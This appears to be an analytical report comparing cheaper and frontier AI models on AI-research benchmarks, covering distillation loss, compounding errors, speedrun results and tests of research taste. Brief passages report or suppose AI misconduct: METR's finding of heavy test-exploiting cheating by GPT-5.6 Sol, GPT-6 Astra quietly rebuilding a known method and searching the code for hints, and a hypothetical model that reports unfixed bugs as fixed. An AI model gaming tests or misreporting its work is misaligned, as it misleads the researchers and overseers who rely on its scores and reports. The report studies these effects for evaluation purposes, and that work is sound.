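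Chance may also explain some of Terra's wins. OpenAI's table has no margins of error, and Terra's lead on PostTrainBench Lite is small, at 1.2 points over 12 combinations. Its lead on NanoGPT is larger, but both models are far below the best human result. These scores are good evidence that Terra roughly matches Sol at small training experiments, but only weak evidence that it is better.

Both scores in a ratio also need to come from the same versions of the models and the test. OpenAI lists August versions of Sol and Luna under the same names as the July ones. Sol's score on ExploitBench, another hacking test, rose from 73.5% in July to 78.5% in September after OpenAI changed the scoring and the software used to run the test.

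### What the ratio says about distillation

OpenAI does not say that it distilled Terra or Luna from Sol. Its system card describes the whole family's training in general terms, as training on public, licensed and other data followed by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) attributes the savings to models trained to do more per token, better software for running them, and an agent system that repeats less work.

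According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short, loosely specified prompt, and Sol then found the settings, selected the chips and started Luna's post-training. Sol adapted the settings from its own post-training. This was an engineer's work, and it was not distillation because Sol did not act as Luna's teacher. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, said the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

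The ratios therefore measure the loss between tiers of OpenAI's product line, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it comes from size, training data or method. Measuring the effect of distillation would require training the same small model with and without a teacher, much as Kajitsuka and colleagues compared their students with the undistilled originals. A developer choosing a research assistant, though, needs to know how large the loss is more than what caused it.

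### Why a matched score is not a matched ability

Even a cheap model that retained 100% on every test in the table could be a worse researcher. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, makes the general argument. Wang says that research on distillation relies on a hidden "retention assumption":

if m(S) ≈ m(T), then c(S) ≈ c(T)

If a student model matches its teacher's main test score, it does not follow that it matches the teacher in other abilities that matter in use, such as knowing when to doubt an answer. Suppose two models each fix 30 out of 41 bugs. The first reports the remaining 11 as unsolved, while the second reports them as fixed. They have the same score, but a team using the second model would build new experiments on 11 broken ones.

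Wang describes distillation as a "lossy projection". Training compares the student and teacher on only some of what the teacher does, such as its final answers, and on a particular set of inputs. The student is under no pressure to match the rest. Wang defines the loss in an ability c as

Δ = average over x of d( T's behavior on x, S's behavior on x )

where x is a situation in which the ability matters and d is a suitable measure of difference. The choice of situations is the important part. A student might recover from its own mistakes much less well than the teacher, but a test made up of short, clean problems would rarely give it a mistake to recover from.

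Wang sorts the losses found in earlier research into nine kinds, including losses in calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness to unusual inputs, and variety of output. The example closest to AI research is MetaCompress, a method for testing distilled models of code. It rewrites programs without changing what they do, then checks whether the student still behaves like its teacher. Under adversarial attack, the performance of some students that had kept their accuracy fell up to 285% more than their teachers' did, and accuracy tests missed differences in up to 62% of behavior. These are the worst cases, which Wang presents as proof that such losses exist, and he does not estimate their usual size.

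Wang recommends checking how coding agents debug, write tests, use tools and recover from failed attempts. Suitable tests would include failed patches, ambiguous instructions and the student's own earlier work. Wang also proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" explaining what the student is for, which abilities it needs, what it lost and why the remaining losses are acceptable. The developer of a research assistant might state that the student fixes nearly as many bugs as its teacher but reports more failed repairs as successful, and that this is acceptable because a stronger model checks every repair.

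This argument applies to Luna as well, because it doesn't depend on how the cheap model was made. For example, one test in OpenAI's system card measures whether a model avoids overwriting a user's changes to files. Sol scored 0.83, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73. This difference would not appear in any coding score, but it matters to a team whose agents share files with dozens of other people and agents.

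Wang concedes that many of these abilities are hard to define or measure, especially when a developer can see only the teacher's outputs, and that some of a teacher's behavior is not worth preserving. For example, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected an unusually high rate of cheating, including exploiting bugs in the tests, and decided that the resulting score did not reliably measure the model's ability. A student that cheated less would be a better researcher but might have a lower retention ratio.

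### The GPT-6 family and rival models

In September 2026, OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, followed by cheaper models called GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Sol, the flagship's name in the previous generation, is now the name of the middle model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at $50 per million output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports $10 for Sol and $0.50 for Luna, a fifth and a hundredth of Astra's price. OpenAI says it used similar training methods for all three, but again does not say that it distilled the cheaper ones.

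The table combines figures from the Astra announcement with figures for Sol from *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) and from an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | Sol retains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 59.3 | 56.4 | 95% |
| DeepSWE (long coding tasks) | 74.1 | 68.8 | 93% |
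| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6 | 60.5 | 83% |
| ExploitBench (older software flaws) | 100 | 81.7 | 82% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding software flaws) | 85.4 | 66.3 | 78% |
| ExploitGym (building working attacks) | 42.4 | 22.1 | 52% |
| ExploitBench (flaws from June to August 2026) | 31.5 | 5.5 | 17% |
| Sandbox Bench (mostly undisclosed flaws) | 45.5 | 4.5 | 10% |

The results follow the same pattern as in July. Sol keeps more than 90% of Astra's score on professional and coding tasks, but much less on the hardest tests. Luna loses far more, scoring 43.4% on the older ExploitBench and having no successes on the newer one.

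Memorization can also inflate retention ratios, as the two versions of ExploitBench suggest. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities during training raised scores on the original test. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw that it recalled. The newer version contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends, and Sol's retention is 17% on it, compared with 82% on the original. Memorization probably does not explain the whole drop, because the original test gives partial credit for progress toward an attack, while the figures for the newer one count only complete successes. Still, AI research consists largely of problems that were not in any model's training data, so a retention ratio from fresh problems is the better guide.

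On the research tests, Astra raised the debugging score to 78.05%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna scored slightly lower than the GPT-5.6 models of the same names. If the GPT-5.6 models' July scores of 68.3% and 50.8% still apply, GPT-6 Sol reaches at most about 88% of Astra's score and GPT-6 Luna at most about 65%. On KernelGen, Sol did worse than its predecessor, while Luna did about as well.

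Yet the new Sol beat the old one on Agents' Last Exam, by 56.4% to 53.6%, at a third of the old one's launch price. A cheap model can improve at professional work in general while getting slightly worse at AI research. So a developer cannot assume that each new generation of cheap models will be a better research assistant than the last, even if it costs much less.

There is less evidence from other companies. OpenAI's Astra announcement includes scores for Anthropic and Google models, but none on its AI research tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores below Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index (63.1 to 65.7), ties it on GPQA Diamond at 93.7%, and beats it on DeepSWE. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work through a command line, Opus 5 scores 30.0%, or 57% of Fable 5.1's 52.6%.

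Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the company's cheaper line, shows a pattern similar to Luna's. It scores about the same as Astra on some popular tests and much lower on others, even within coding. It scores 95.3% on GPQA Diamond and 73.8% on DeepSWE, both within a point of Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test of command-line work, it scores 19.1% and Astra scores 57.9%.

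## Testing cheaper models on debugging and long experiments

A cheap model that nearly matches the frontier model on short tasks can still do much worse on long ones, because small differences in reliability add up. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. Then

chance of finishing = p^n

A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 97% right finishes it only 5% of the time. The second model's retention ratio is 98% on a single step but 13% on the whole task.

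Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to give the longest task a model can finish with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s set at 50%, the first model can manage about 69 steps. The second can manage about 23, a third as many, because it makes three times as many mistakes per step.

Real research is more forgiving, because an agent can notice a mistake and fix it. If it repairs a share r of its mistakes, a step stays wrong with probability (1 − p) × (1 − r), and

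chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))^n

| Share of mistakes repaired | 99% of steps right at first | 97% of steps right at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% |
| Half | 61% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 74% |

A less accurate model can end up with fewer uncorrected mistakes if it repairs nine in ten of them and the more accurate model repairs only half. Short tests can miss this because they mostly measure how often a model is right the first time. Some mistakes are also much easier to notice than others. A crash produces an error message, but a badly chosen setting may only make the results slightly worse.

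Both formulas assume that a model is equally reliable from start to finish. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving each model a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then naming one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was a failure to carry out a known procedure.

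The researchers tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but the larger models kept the running total correct for much longer. Within 15 turns, even the best model got the total wrong more than half the time. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models did worse on later turns, and larger size did not prevent this. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

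Sinha and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of a larger model by combining several answers from a smaller one, but it didn't work. This suggests that using many copies of a cheap model may not make up for its unreliability. However, they tested 2025 models without tools, whereas research agents can run their code to check it.

### Days of experiments on one problem

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, describes a much more realistic test. The company tested 18 models on a single research problem, in 153 runs with no human help. Each run had eight Nvidia H200 chips, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

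The problem came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Prime Intellect used a version that counts training steps instead of time. Each agent started with a script that trained a 124-million-parameter model to a set level of quality in 3,290 steps, and had to reach the same quality in fewer. The best human entry claimed 2,600 steps, so

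share of the gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

The agents had no internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with different seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a run. The average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about one time in a thousand.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each model. The table shows the most relevant Claude and GPT-5.6 models. Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's model tier below Opus.

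| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,170 | 3,110 | 26.1% | 1.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,214 | 3,214 | 11.0% | 1.1 days |

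In the final results, Sonnet 5 closed half as much of the gap as Opus 5 and a third as much as Fable 5. Luna closed 73% as much as Sol, and Terra only 31%. But run lengths varied widely. Sol ran three times as long as Luna and more than five times as long as Terra. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the best one if it looked promising. A model that started slowly therefore had less time to catch up.

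The 24-hour results are a fairer comparison. Sol led Luna by 10 steps, but two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54, so Sol and Luna were effectively tied. Sonnet 5 was 40 steps ahead of Sol, which could also be luck. Fable 5 was 160 steps ahead of Luna, about three times the usual difference between runs, so that lead is probably real.

Fable 5 removed another 284 steps in just over a week, and Sol removed another 118 in five days. Luna removed 60 in less than a day and was still improving at a good rate when its run ended, so nobody knows whether it would have kept up with Sol over six days.

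Terra's result shows that a coding score can be a poor predictor of how a model performs in long experiments. Terra kept 97% of Sol's score on the Coding Agent Index. It also beat Sol by half on OpenAI's NanoGPT test, where Luna barely improved on the original code. In Prime Intellect's experiment, however, Luna finished ahead of Terra. OpenAI's test differed from Prime Intellect's in that it used one chip for less than a day and measured training time. Even so, because the two models swapped places, neither test is a safe basis for choosing between them.

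Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, did better than any of OpenAI's models. It closed 52.2% of the gap in 3.6 days, almost as much as Opus 5. With different agent software, it closed 45.8% in 5.1 days. The difference of 44 steps is within the normal variation between runs.

### What separated the good runs from the bad ones

Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The models differed in how they tested those ideas and what they concluded from the results.

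Random variation made this hard because many improvements were smaller than the difference between two runs of the same script with different seeds. An agent that tested each idea once would often keep bad ideas and reject good ones, but testing every idea eight times would waste most of its compute. Weaker models often abandoned a whole family of ideas after one run and discarded small gains that weren't convincing on their own. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three seeds and used eight only when the evidence justified it.

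Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the random variation. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of trusting the estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that repeating a script with the same seed gave slightly different results, because the chips' arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. These differences were much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knew this could compare two scripts on the same seed and detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

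Crashes and bugs also led to wrong conclusions. Weaker models sometimes treated a failure in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because it had made a scaling error when adding the technique to the script.

Kimi K3 handled a similar failure much better. It tried SOAP, an optimizer (the part of the training program that decides how to adjust the model's parameters), and got a loss of 4.79, far worse than the 3.31 or so from its usual method. It then built a small mathematical problem that reproduced the failure and found that SOAP's adjustments were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the loss. After it repaired the code and ran the training again, the loss fell to 3.57. That was still worse than the usual method, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP, but only after giving it a fair test.

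The best agents also retested old results. After each improvement, they removed earlier changes that no longer helped. They also retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the script. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. One late retest led to a 31-step improvement.

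In the compounding formula, these habits count as repairing mistakes. When an agent wrongly rejects an idea, it gets no error message and loses everything it could have built on that idea. Prime Intellect describes these failures in weaker models generally but does not say how often Luna, Terra or Sonnet 5 made them. The link to cheap models is therefore plausible but indirect.

A separate experiment on the speedrun shows that agents' own records can be misleading. METR (2026) gave six models five days and up to $10,000 each to reduce training time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%. The experiment compared older and newer flagships, not large and small models of the same generation. It still matters to developers who want to use last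 year's frontier model as a cheap researcher, because such a model may work for days without making any real improvement.

Experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs. Switching to a model that cost a tenth as much to run would therefore have cut the total bill by only 9–27%. METR thinks its agents used their chips wastefully, so a better setup would make the model a larger share of the total cost.

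### When the cheap model costs more

Models with cheaper tokens were not always cheaper to run in the *Vals RSI Index*, a test of 27 models on four research tasks by the AI evaluation company Vals AI. The agents had to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, train a small language model, improve the software around an AI grader, and post-train an open model to answer financial questions. Each task had a time limit of 12 to 30 hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting point, 0.5 matches a chosen reference result, and 1 is the theoretical best.

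| Model | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.36 | $1,193 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | $1,675 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.28 | $2,661 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.27 | $3,038 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.27 | $393 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.21 | $547 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.20 | $1,328 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cost more than Fable 5.1 and scored much lower. GPT-6 Sol's price per token is a fifth of Astra's, but its total cost was 88% of Astra's. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra's average score at about an eighth of the cost.

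The match between GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra depends on the mix of tasks. Sol scored lower at training a language model (0.43 vs. 0.48) and higher at improving the grader (0.20 vs. 0.10). Vals AI ran each model only once per task, so small differences mean little.

The post-training task shows how a model can waste a long experiment. Gemini 3.8 Flash was given an open model that answered 35.38% of the financial questions correctly, and submitted a version that answered 3.54% correctly. It had repeated 242 scripted examples to make 2,500 and trained the open model on them. It then chose the final version by whether it could complete simulated tasks, without properly checking whether its answers were right.

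Fable 5.1 trained two new versions of the open model, but neither gave better answers, so it submitted the original with better prompts and scored 39.99%. Opus 5 found that the open model left out a required part of the request in about 84% of its early searches, which caused many of its failures. Opus 5 created training examples that targeted this error and raised the score to 42.20%.

Running more experiments did not reliably help either. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials when training the small language model but finished behind most other models. Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and came close to a published human result. A developer who uses a cheap model to run more experiments may therefore gain little if the model draws poor conclusions from them.

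### Why Sonnet nearly matches Opus on shorter tasks

Cheaper models look better on a newer test. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 research tasks written with help from about 60 AI researchers. Scale AI, a company that helps others build AI systems, released the test in December 2026. The tasks cover ten areas of AI development, from choosing training data to making finished models run faster. Each task has a working starting point and a limit of up to 12 hours on one H100 chip, or the equivalent.

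The score is again the share of a gap the agent closes, this time between the starting point and a perfect result. Each of the 13 models attempted every task three times, and its final score is the average.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all scored about 25–26%. The test does separate strong models from weak ones, since Grok 4.7 scored only 4.7%, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI模型要实现自我改进？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

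Sonnet 5.5 came close to Opus 5.5 on RSI Bench, while Sonnet 5 closed only half as much of the gap as Opus 5 in the speedrun. One possible reason is that Sonnet 5.5 is closer to Opus 5.5 in ability than Sonnet 5 is to Opus 5. But the length of the tests probably matters too. The speedrun used up to 192 chip-hours in the first day, 16 times the limit on RSI Bench. Sonnet 5 was 75 steps behind Opus 5 after that day and 185 steps behind by the end, so a one-day test would have missed most of the difference. Opus 5 ran for about a day longer, but Sonnet 5 had gained only 15 steps in its second day.

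The type of work also differs. The speedrun is a pre-training problem, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on RSI Bench's pre-training tasks. Scores this low leave little room for models to differ. RSI Bench's overall average also includes post-training and infrastructure, where agents make more progress and Sonnet 5.5 may be closer to Opus 5.5.

Finally, Prime Intellect reported each model's best run, while Yi and Gosai averaged all attempts. Reporting only the best run favors a model with erratic results, because its failures don't count.

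Test length is the explanation with the clearest support, because the speedrun gap grew over time. Running Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the same multi-day problem would show whether it is right. RSI Bench is good evidence that a cheaper model can do nearly as well as a more expensive one on well-defined research tasks that take a few hours of computing. Both models still achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

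Yi and Gosai found that agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or took shortcuts. Stopping early is the easiest of these to fix. Prime Intellect messaged its agents to keep going whenever they got stuck, and METR's software also pushed agents to continue. A simple program can do this for a cheap model, but it can't identify which results the model should distrust.

### How long a task cheap models can manage

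Another way to compare models is by the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model takes. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

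METR publishes few results for cheap models, and most of the useful comparisons are from 2025. *tdko's Shortform*, an online forum thread, gives time horizons of 68 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4 and 80 minutes for Claude Opus 4, and of 78 minutes for OpenAI's o4-mini and 92 minutes for o3. In both pairs, the cheaper model managed tasks about 85% as long. If the compounding formula holds, the cheaper model makes about 18% more unrepaired mistakes per step, which is a fairly small difference.

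The gap was larger on machine learning research. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's records to compare models on seven research engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 62% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%, a retention ratio of 73%. Opus 4.5 was also about two months newer, so the difference in size or price may not explain the whole gap. The next Opus model, 4.6, reached 97%, a larger gain over Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 had over Sonnet 4.5.

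These figures don't show whether today's cheap models would keep 85% of a frontier model's time horizon on tasks that take days. METR has warned since May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

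## Testing research taste and original ideas

The agents in the last section started with a goal and a score to improve. Researchers also have to decide what is worth doing, which takes research taste. Evaluators can test four parts of research taste separately: choosing a problem, predicting which idea will work, picking the next experiment, and inventing a method. A cheap model that fixes bugs nearly as well as a frontier model may still be much worse at these.

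Research taste is hard to score because there is no answer key. Each test needs a substitute, such as expert opinion or the work that human researchers later published, and a model can score well on the substitute without having good taste. The results matter here only if they show whether expensive models beat cheap ones by a wider margin than on ordinary benchmarks.

### Choosing a problem

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can tell good research projects from bad ones, as judged by ten AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently scored one at least two points above the other. The model being tested has to pick the higher-scoring one. Guessing would get 50%,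 and other researchers agree with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

Baig and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. In one, they told the model to predict the researcher's choice, and in the other, they asked for the model's own opinion.

| Model | Predicting the researcher | Own opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52% | 46% |
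| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% | 56% |

Sol beat Luna by 17.5 points on OpenAI's research debugging test, but here the two tied at chance level when predicting the researcher's judgments, and Luna scored higher when they gave their own opinions. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference between them. Haiku 4.5's good result is also uncertain, because its score dropped noticeably when Baig and colleagues removed the proposals that appeared in the most pairs.

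Only Fable 5 showed a hint of research taste on this test. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, while no other model improved consistently with more effort. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. On those 18, models tended to pick the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were told not to focus on this.

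Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of taste. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and one of them supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers. A model with better judgment than that researcher would lose points on those 38 questions whenever the two disagreed.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used published research as the standard. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared the proposals with the papers people published in 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Some agents were told only which area to work in, while others also had an assigned topic, a map of popular directions or access to other agents' proposals.

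The comparison has two parts. Citation matching measures whether proposals draw on the same earlier work as the new papers:

overlap = works cited by both ÷ works cited by either

If a proposal and a paper each cite 30 works and share 10 of them, the overlap is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Zhong and colleagues found the closest paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each paper, then combined the average overlaps from the two sets of matches. To compare ideas, a language model split each document into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. It then checked how much of each human paper appeared in similar proposals, giving more weight to the parts that papers rarely share.

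Human researchers don't match one another closely either, so Zhong and colleagues used how closely the 2026 papers matched one another as a human baseline. The agents reached about 26% of that baseline on citations and 18% on ideas.

These results are weak evidence about what cheap models lose, because Zhong and colleagues tested no flagship models and no two sizes of the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite come from their makers' cheaper lines, and the other four models have downloadable weights. The more capable models did not match more ideas, and predicting what a field will do next is evidently different from writing a good proposal. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest average rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, but its proposals were rated 46.9, close to the 49.5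 for human papers.

The expert ratings are therefore more informative than the matching scores, although they cover only 16 proposals per model. Reviewers thought DeepSeek's proposals were sounder than the human papers but less likely to succeed. Across all six models, the proposals that resembled no human paper scored 26 points below the human papers on expected success, while the other proposals scored 15 points below. This suggests the agents' unusual ideas were mostly weak, not opportunities people had missed. But the reviewers labeled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their ratings.

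The agents were better at finding problems than at deciding how to solve them. On automated research, one group of DeepSeek agents reached 16% of the human level at matching problems but only 6% at matching approaches. When Zhong and colleagues had two of the cheap models write up to 17 times as many proposals, matching still leveled off well below the human level. Running more copies of a cheap model may therefore be a poor substitute for research taste.

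Another possible standard is how quickly a paper gathers citations. Baig and colleagues note that others have used this measure. It requires no expert panel, but it favors fashionable topics and famous authors. It also misses ideas that companies use without publishing them.

### Predicting which idea will work

Once a research team has chosen a problem, it usually has more ideas than it can try. To test how well a model chooses among ideas, researchers need ideas with known results that the model has not seen. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past machine learning competitions, then ran the changes to measure their effects. They asked five models to predict each new score from the idea and the code. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 ideas.

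The main measure is R², which is 0 if predictions have no linear relationship with results and 1 if they follow a straight line exactly. It also gives an estimate of how much a model's choices are worth. Suppose predictions and results both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r = √R². An idea predicted to be z standard deviations above average will then turn out, on average, to be r × z above it. A model that picks the idea with the highest prediction can therefore expect

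gain from the chosen idea = √R² × gain from the best idea

with both gains measured from the average idea.

| Model | R² | Predicted direction correctly | Expected share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The weaker models fall further behind here than on ordinary research tasks. Kimi K3's average score on the Vals RSI Index was 78% of Astra's, but its expected share of the best gain is only 58% of Astra's. By the same formula, Kimi K3 would need to choose from roughly 400 ideas to do as well as Opus 5.5 choosing from ten. That estimate is rough because it depends on the extreme ends of the bell curve.

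Kimi K3 had trouble judging ideas rather than implementing them. Bansal and colleagues had Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1 each implement both models' ideas, and 58 of 66 ideas had nearly the same effect whichever model wrote the code. Raising reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for Astra, but hardly changed it for the two weaker models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

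These numbers may overstate how well all the models judge ideas. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that the results would cover a wide range. A real team chooses among ideas that are all meant to help, and those are probably harder to tell apart. Accuracy also varied widely by task, with Astra's R² ranging from 0.81 on one competition to 0.02 on another. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 come from different companies than the three leaders, so differences in training may explain the gap as well as size does.

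Training may improve this skill directly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tries this with models of 8 billion parameters.

### Picking the next experiment

A good experiment shows which of several explanations is right. The skill of designing one is easiest to test in a simulation, where the evaluator knows the true explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) simulated 200 chemical reactions, each of which followed one of 20 known mechanisms. A model could run five experiments on each reaction, choosing the starting amounts of three substances. After each experiment, it was shown how well every mechanism fitted the data so far.

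Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 identified the mechanism more often than two standard statistical methods for choosing experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as the weaker of those methods. This is some evidence that the cheaper tier has weaker experimental judgment, although Haiku 4.5 is about six months older than Opus 4.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the more recent GPT-5.4, so newer models did not always do better.

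Kuroki and colleagues also had two language models grade the written reasoning. Weaker models usually recognized which mechanisms were still plausible but often failed to design an experiment to distinguish them. In one example, two models had narrowed the possibilities to the same few mechanisms. One proposed limiting the starting material, because one mechanism needed extra and should stall while the others continued. The other proposed adding some of the finished product, which had little to do with the main difference between the mechanisms. An agent with this weakness might correctly list the possible causes of a failed training run, then choose a test that can't tell them apart.

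The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The grades for experimental design correlated closely with success at identifying mechanisms, but one of two chemistry experts agreed only moderately with them. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to reason through each step explicitly, the models' written predictions improved, but their success rates did not clearly change. An evaluator who grades only the reasoning could therefore credit a model with better experiments when only its explanations have improved.

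Anthropic tested the same skill on its own research. It found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

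These figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better taste than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If w is the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours, and the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, then

overall win rate = w × 64% + (1 − w) × 20%

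Mythos Preview would win half the time only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours. The judging is also a problem because the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but could only guess where the model's suggestion would have led.

The test is still useful for comparing models. The gain of 13 points in about five months looks modest beside Claude's gain on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, where its success rate rose by 50 points, to 76%, in the six months to May 2026. The scales differ, so this is only weak evidence that judgment improves more slowly than engineering. The 13-point gain does suggest that a developer using last year's frontier model as a cheap researcher would get somewhat worse judgment. Anthropic's chart includes Haiku and Sonnet models, but it mainly compares the company's best models at two dates, not cheap and expensive models of the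 same generation.

### Inventing a method

Testing whether a model can invent something requires a problem with a known good solution that the model has never seen. Owen and Bye built their test, InnovationEval, around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best attempt of any model that had not seen the method's paper. It reached 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% under more generous scoring, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 made no real gain.

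Such a test stops measuring invention once the answer enters a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so, and it searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several disappointing experiments. So a cheap model could fail this test even if it is original.

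Owen and Bye report no results for cheap models, and a retention ratio would mean little when frontier scores are this low. InnovationEval also covers only one problem, and another might give a different result. But the result fits Prime Intellect's speedrun, where no model invented a fundamentally new method either. It also fits the public record of discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reported in August that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply, while that of optimizations had not sped up dramatically. METR cautions that AI companies may have made discoveries they haven't disclosed.

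### What cheap models lose by lacking taste

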